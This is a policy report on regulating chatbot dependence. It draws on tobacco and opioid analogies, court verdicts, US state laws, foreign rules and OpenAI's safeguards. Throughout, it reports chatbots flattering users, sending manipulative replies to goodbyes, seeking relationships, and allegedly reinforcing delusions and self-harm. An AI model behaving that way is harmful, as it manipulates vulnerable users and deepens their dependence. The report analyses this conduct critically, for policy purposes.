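The jury reached the same conclusions about YouTube. According to Good Morning America, ten jurors sided with K.G.M. on every question and two sided with the companies. Ten votes are enough for a civil verdict in California. The jury awarded her $3 million, holding Meta responsible for 70% of it, and another $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused to order a new trial and that both companies appealed in July.

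The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for harmful design without a diagnosis of addiction. It is weaker as scientific evidence, because the jurors had to decide only what probably happened to one person. The next Los Angeles plaintiff, a minor from Florida, dropped similar claims against Meta, according to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny*.

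A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled consumers about safety and endangered children, in a case mainly about sexual exploitation. The jury imposed a $375 million penalty, at $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, comparing the psychological harm from Meta's platforms to pollution from factories. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he also ordered warnings, restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, but set no deadline. Meta said it would appeal.

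The judge didn't restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, because doing so only at Meta would have put the company at a disadvantage against its competitors. This is the problem Bernstein describes, and a court can't solve it in a case against only one company.

School districts are suing social media companies in federal court. The first case due for trial, from Breathitt County, Kentucky, ended in settlements worth about $27 million, more than the district's annual budget. Meta paid $9 million, Snap and TikTok $8 million each, and YouTube slightly over $2 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. A case from Tucson, Arizona, should go to trial in January 2027, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches settlement before first federal social media addiction bellwether trial*.

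### Age limits, warnings and advertising bans

The United States raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in 2019. Four years earlier, the Institute of Medicine had projected that doing so would eventually reduce smoking by about 12%. An age limit suits cigarettes because children lose nothing useful by going without them. A similar limit on all chatbots would also deprive them of help with homework, and one that covered only companion apps would miss teenagers who confide in ChatGPT. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) finds no meaningful policy distinction between companion apps and general-purpose chatbots when people use both for company.

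Age limits are also harder to enforce on chatbots. A shop assistant can look at a customer's identity card, but an app has to collect personal data to check age, and American privacy law restricts collecting it from children under 13. Parental consent is not an easy solution, because children routinely get round parental controls, according to Bernstein. An age limit on particular features, such as romantic roleplay, would still need age checks, but children would lose much less if the checks wrongly excluded them.

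Large warnings on cigarette packets have taught smokers about the risks and encouraged some to try to quit, though their effect on smoking seems modest. In the K.G.M. trial, Meta and YouTube argued that no warning would have changed the plaintiff's behaviour, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The jury disagreed, but the argument may hold for one common chatbot warning. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that advice came from an AI didn't significantly reduce the effect of flattery. A more specific warning, such as "I have heard only your side of this quarrel", might work better, and researchers could easily test it.

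The WHO estimates that comprehensive bans on tobacco advertising reduce consumption by about 7%, while partial bans do little because companies advertise elsewhere. A ban on advertising companion apps might stop some lonely people from trying one. It would do little about general assistants, which people often start using for work before they confide in them. Banning advertisements inside chatbots might achieve more, because it would remove one reason for companies to prolong conversations.

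### Taxes and prescriptions

Taxes are among the most effective controls on tobacco. In rich countries, a 10% increase in price reduces consumption by about 4%. Many people use chatbots for free, so a tax on subscriptions would miss them and might push companies towards advertising. A per-minute tax would apply at the same rate to someone practising Spanish and someone who can't stop checking for messages.

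Britain's tax on sugary drinks suggests another approach. The rate depends on how much sugar a drink contains. Manufacturers responded by changing their recipes, and average sugar content in the affected drinks fell by more than 40% between 2015 and 2019. To copy this approach, a government would need to measure something harmful in a chatbot as reliably as a laboratory measures sugar. Sycophancy scores are far less reliable, since different tests often rank the same models differently.

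Prescriptions keep opioids available to patients while limiting their supply, but cutting back can be dangerous. Doctors in the United States prescribed about half as many opioids in 2023 as in 2012. Over the same period, annual opioid overdose deaths rose from about 23,000 to about 79,000, as heroin and then illegal fentanyl spread. Some people who lost access to pills turned to these more dangerous drugs. Chatbot users who lose access to a well-supervised companion might similarly move to an app with fewer safeguards, or run a model on their own computer, where no company could intervene.

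Requiring a prescription for everyday chatbots would be absurd, but a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could reasonably face the same tests as other treatments. Bernstein would go further and require approval for any companion chatbot, even if its maker claims no medical purpose, because she thinks regulators should look at a product's effects on health instead of its intended use. She sees proposed bans for minors as recalls that would end once companies proved their products safe.

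Recalls are familiar and usually voluntary, and the threat of one might make companies more careful. Proving safety is harder. Drug approval takes years, while companies replace their models every few months. A trial large enough to detect a change in suicides would also need millions of people. Regulators could realistically require smaller trials that measure attachment, sleep and time with friends, along with tests of how a chatbot responds to people in crisis.

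### Design standards and disclosure

Tobacco and opioids both show how design standards can fail. "Light" cigarettes produced less tar when a machine smoked them, but people inhaled more deeply or smoked more, and gained no meaningful health benefit. In 2010 OxyContin's maker made the pills harder to crush. People misused OxyContin less, but some switched to heroin. Design standards for chatbots should therefore be based on what happens to users, because a feature that looks dangerous may not matter, and a company can follow a rule without making its product safer.

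In July 2026 Representative Becca Balint introduced the Addictive Design Act, which would bar chatbots from offering minors features such as typing bubbles and avatars. Companies could pay up to $5,000 for each child affected, according to *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). There is better evidence against manipulative replies to a goodbye than against typing bubbles, though typing bubbles may well make a chatbot seem more human. The manipulative replies kept people talking in an experiment, and Flourish did without them. Limits on relationship-seeking also look promising. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, chatbots that were less relationship-seeking caused less attachment, and people found them about as helpful.

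Time limits are simpler to enforce but less precise. A limit like New Mexico's, ninety hours a month or about three hours a day, would never affect someone who loses sleep and friends over forty minutes of chatting a day. Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at Cambridge, is working with developers of companion apps on "friction", such as pauses and requests for consent, according to The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025). Friction could be timed to help such a person, for example by making the app ask at two in the morning whether they want to continue.

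Disclosure may be the most useful lesson from tobacco. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced cigarette companies to release millions of internal documents, which showed what the companies had known and helped later plaintiffs and regulators. The number of lives saved by these disclosures is hard to estimate because taxes and smoking bans spread during the same period. Similar lawsuits might expose chatbot companies' research. Florida has sued OpenAI, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the case to guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers whether or not it succeeds.

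Waiting for lawsuits is slow, though, and voluntary openness may not last. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies once gave outside researchers access to their data. No law protected that access, so the companies could withdraw it at any time, Belli (2026) writes in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*.

Chatbot companies could supply many of the figures missing from the comparison with tobacco and opioids, such as how many people repeatedly delete an app and return to it, or whether a new model makes people chat later into the night. They would need to publish only totals, not conversations, which would seriously invade users' privacy. A law that only required companies to publish their existing research could backfire, because companies may stop doing research that could produce bad news. Regulators would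 do better to specify what every company must measure.

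## Laws, liability and product safeguards

As of December 2026, adults have little legal protection against becoming dependent on a chatbot they confide in. In New York and California, companies must sometimes tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and must have a plan for referring users who mention suicide to a crisis service. The first American limits on flattery start in 2027 but protect only children. If a chatbot harms an adult, the main remedy is a lawsuit.

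### Notices and crisis referrals

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and covers users of all ages. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* limits the law to chatbots that remember past conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and sustain a personal dialogue. It exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so the law may not cover general assistants.

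Companies must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) also requires them to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (required at most once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations.

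The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers more products than New York's law. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for more than that. Someone who confides in ChatGPT is therefore probably protected in California but perhaps not in New York.

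SB 243 requires companies to have a crisis protocol for all users and to disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers dropped the ban, which could have protected dependent adults.

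### Limits on flattery, for children only

On 10 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). By default, children can then use a company's companion chatbots for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications will be off and memory will be restricted. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

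Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from flattering children excessively, simulating romantic interest, discouraging breaks or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over actual harm.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), signed into law on 28 October, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars 12 "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s, including "flattery or sycophancy", personal opinions, and any suggestion that the chatbot has a relationship with the user. The law covers almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, including general assistants. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

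New York's law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, says the broad wording makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. Even researchers who use a careful definition of sycophancy often disagree about which replies fit it.

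New York's restriction on memory could also backfire. It bars chatbots from using personal information that a child disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should weaken the child's bond with the chatbot, because the chatbot can't ask on Thursday about Monday's quarrel. But the rule, read literally, also stops the chatbot from considering that a child mentioned suicide the night before. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for the child's safety.

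Another weakness of California's law is a likely gap in protection for minors. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors in a section with no delayed start, so those duties will presumably lapse on 1 January 2027, when new California laws normally take effect. Most of their replacements begin six months later.

Independent audits are due by 2029, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI, whose platform is being sold for about $32 million, almost certainly falls below that threshold. The largest general assistants may therefore face audits years before most companion apps do.

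The requirement to alert parents is also limited. Under the text of the California law, a company facing a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either alert a parent whose account is linked or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, if it learns that the conversations led to serious self-harm or death. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes the requirement more broadly, reporting that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

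The state Senate passed SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly passed it by 64 to 4, with OpenAI's support. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using chatbots. California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of specified harms. SB 1119 instead requires reasonable precautions, which companies can more realistically provide.

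### Therapy laws and the federal government

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional, and barred therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law protects adults as well as children, but it may not cover a companion chatbot that comforts a depressed user without claiming to offer therapy. Nevada and Utah also have laws on mental health chatbots.

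In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots, protect children and make money from engagement. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The inquiry could produce some of the missing figures on heavy use, but it doesn't penalise anyone.

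Several bills in Congress would go further, mostly to protect children. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check every user's age. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June 2026, responds partly to concern about children's emotional dependence, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A third bill would bar chatbots from romantic interactions with children. In late October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

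Congress could also weaken the state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House proposal from June that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on companies. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order can't repeal those laws, and it proposed that Congress not override states' child safety rules.

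### Rules in other countries

The EU's AI Act offers adults broader protection, at least on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI that harmfully exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since August 2026 companies have also had to tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious.

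A regulator would still have to prove significant harm. A clingy farewell that keeps someone talking for another minute probably isn't enough, though a pattern of such replies that isolated the user might be. One of the clearest European penalties for a companion app so far has come from privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million, two years after ordering the company to stop processing Italians' data.

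China's approach addresses dependence most directly. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that applied to adults as well as children. The draft required companies to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if someone threatened suicide. To comply, a company would have to analyse users' emotions closely, which is a serious intrusion in a country where the state can demand access to data.

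Britain's Online Safety Act, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, was designed mainly for social media and search. It covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but not every private conversation with a companion chatbot. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap. Australia's industry codes, in force since March 2026, require companion apps to check users' ages before allowing sexual conversations or content that encourages self-harm. The country's online safety regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million, and in 2025 it ordered four companion app companies to explain how they protect children.

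The table sorts the main duties by whom they protect.

| Duty | Protects adults too | Protects only children |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | New York, California, EU | Extra reminders in California |
| Crisis protocols | New York, California | Parental alerts in California from July 2027 |
| Age limits | None | Australia's codes; proposed GUARD Act |
| Limits on design | EU ban on harmful manipulation; China's draft | New York from January 2027; California from July 2027 |

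Only the limits on design directly address dependence. California will restrict manipulative replies only when the user saying goodbye is a child, even though the experiment that showed such replies work used adult participants.

### Is a chatbot's reply a product or speech?

People who sue over harm from chatbots usually rely on older areas of law. Plaintiffs claiming a design defect argue that the product was unreasonably dangerous, often because a safer design was available. Those claiming failure to warn argue that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell users. Those claiming negligence argue that the company failed to take reasonable care.

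The most important early ruling came in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, which had invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In May 2025 Judge Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech, according to an Associated Press report republished by Middle Tennessee State University. But she ruled that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output.

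Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. A missing age check is clearly part of the design. A flattering reply is harder to classify, because it consists of words but results from choices the company made in training the model. If courts count only features such as age checks as design, they may leave out flattery, the behaviour that most concerns researchers.

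Conway dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, Futurism reports. Because the case later settled, no appeals court reviewed her ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

Critics think the judge was wrong about free speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the ruling unfortunate. The free speech group FIRE argues that courts have long rejected similar claims against other media. A novelist generally isn't liable if a reader imitates a character's suicide. But a chatbot, unlike a novel, adapts its output to each user's messages, including suicidal ones.

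In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that early victories like Garcia's may either give plaintiffs false hope or lead to lawsuits that overwhelm and destroy the AI industry.

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its maker has a weaker claim to this protection. Character.AI could argue that users wrote many of its characters, but its model still produced the conversations. The court didn't decide the question in Garcia's case because the company relied on the First Amendment instead.

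### Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide

A family suing over a suicide usually has to show that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the death, not that it was the only cause. The family must also overcome a traditional rule that treats suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between earlier wrongdoing and the death. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant should have foreseen the suicide and had a duty to prevent it.

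Chat logs can help show that a company could have foreseen the danger. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. If so, it is harder for the company to argue that nobody could have known. OpenAI answers that he broke its terms of use, and also points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and ChatGPT's referrals to help.

Those referrals could support either side. They may show that OpenAI took precautions, or that its system detected the danger and let the conversation continue. A jury might also decide that OpenAI was negligent but that Adam would have died anyway. But since January 2026, California law has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

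Winning doesn't guarantee payment. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits, and people with claims against Character.AI must now compete with its other creditors.

### Lawsuits by states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction, according to WUSF's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports.

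On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. The Canadian province of British Columbia had sued OpenAI a month earlier.

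These cases rely largely on consumer protection law. Unlike a family suing over a death, a state can often win by proving that a company misled the public about safety, without proving that the product caused a particular death. It can also demand changes to the product. In August 2026 Meta agreed to strengthen safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

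OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young people and wants rules that apply to the whole industry. The Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may predate August 2026, when the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens. That wouldn't excuse earlier harm, but it could affect which changes a court orders.

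### What companies have changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change when it ended open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day and gradually reducing that limit. They could still use the app to create content such as stories and videos. The ban reduces children's exposure to the risks seen in earlier cases only if the company correctly identifies which users are under 18.

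Researchers could measure the ban's effects by comparing users just under 18 with those just over 18. The two groups should be similar apart from the ban, so a sudden difference in sleep, loneliness or time with friends at age 18 would suggest that the ban had an effect. Researchers would need to follow people who left the app, since some may have moved to another one.

OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as memory. It may alert them if it believes their child is in serious danger. The company estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applies stricter settings to those it thinks are under 18. Adults can name a trusted contact for OpenAI to alert in a crisis. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to models that take longer to produce a reply.

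The most detailed results come from OpenAI's own October 2025 report on a GPT-5 update developed with more than 170 clinicians. The company estimated that the update reduced unsatisfactory replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in real conversations. On difficult test conversations, the new version met OpenAI's standards 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found 42% fewer unsatisfactory replies on the same subject.

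These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standards and chose the tests. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. The figures also cover only the chatbot's replies, so they don't show whether users became less dependent or spent more time with friends.

In October 2026 Common Sense Media found in independent tests that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens didn't work as intended, the Associated Press reports. The group urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version.

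### Do labels, reminders and referrals work?

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human probably does little to reduce flattery's influence, judging by the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Labels still help anyone who has mistaken a chatbot for a person, but most companion users already know they are talking to a chatbot, as did the woman whose Character.AI companion frightened her with a suicide threat.

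Few users will ever see a break reminder that appears every three hours. Average use of Character.AI was at most 93 minutes a day, according to Public Citizen. Even Bowen Wan's roughly 200 messages a day might not have triggered a reminder. At one a minute, they would have taken more than three hours, but they were probably spread over more than one conversation.

California's two-hour daily limit for children will affect more people, but it is still longer than the average daily use of Character.AI. Turning off notifications may do more for someone who chats only briefly but in the middle of the night, because it removes one reason to wake up and check the phone.

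Crisis referrals cost companies little and could save lives, so there is a good case for requiring them even without strong evidence that they work. But they can fail when a conversation continues, as they did for Adam Raine. From July 2027, California will require companies to report how many referrals they make. A high number could mean that a company detects distress well, has unusually distressed users, or sends referrals to people who don't need them. It would be more useful to know how many people contacted the crisis service they were referred to and whether the chatbot's later replies were safe.

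### Privacy, free expression and loss of support

Age checks meant to protect children also affect adults' privacy. Companies in New York must check that a user isn't a minor before offering any of the 12 banned features, so adults will have to prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. The law requires companies to delete the age data and to offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous. California relies mainly on an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, which should reveal less about the user. Companies there can instead apply the children's protections to everyone.

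Alerting parents could endanger a teenager who confides in a chatbot because a parent is violent, or would throw them out for being gay. California doesn't require an alert that could expose the child to serious harm, but the company may have only a few messages to judge by. Fear of an alert could also stop some teenagers from mentioning suicide at all. Alerting a trusted contact chosen by the user avoids some of these problems, but the people who most need help may have nobody to choose.

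Limits on a chatbot's opinions raise the strongest free speech objections. If a 16-year-old in New York asked whether she was wrong to exclude a friend, the reply "I think you should apologise" could count as a prohibited personal opinion, even though flattering chatbots too rarely give such honest replies. A safer rule would target false claims of feeling and manipulative pressure to keep chatting, and allow honest advice.

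Some protections could also remove support when a child needs it. California's ban on encouraging emotional reliance still allows chatbots to give information about abuse and neglect, but the state's time limits make no explicit exception for a child who reaches the limit while describing abuse. Companies could reduce this risk by letting the chatbot finish the conversation and help the child reach a person before the session ends.
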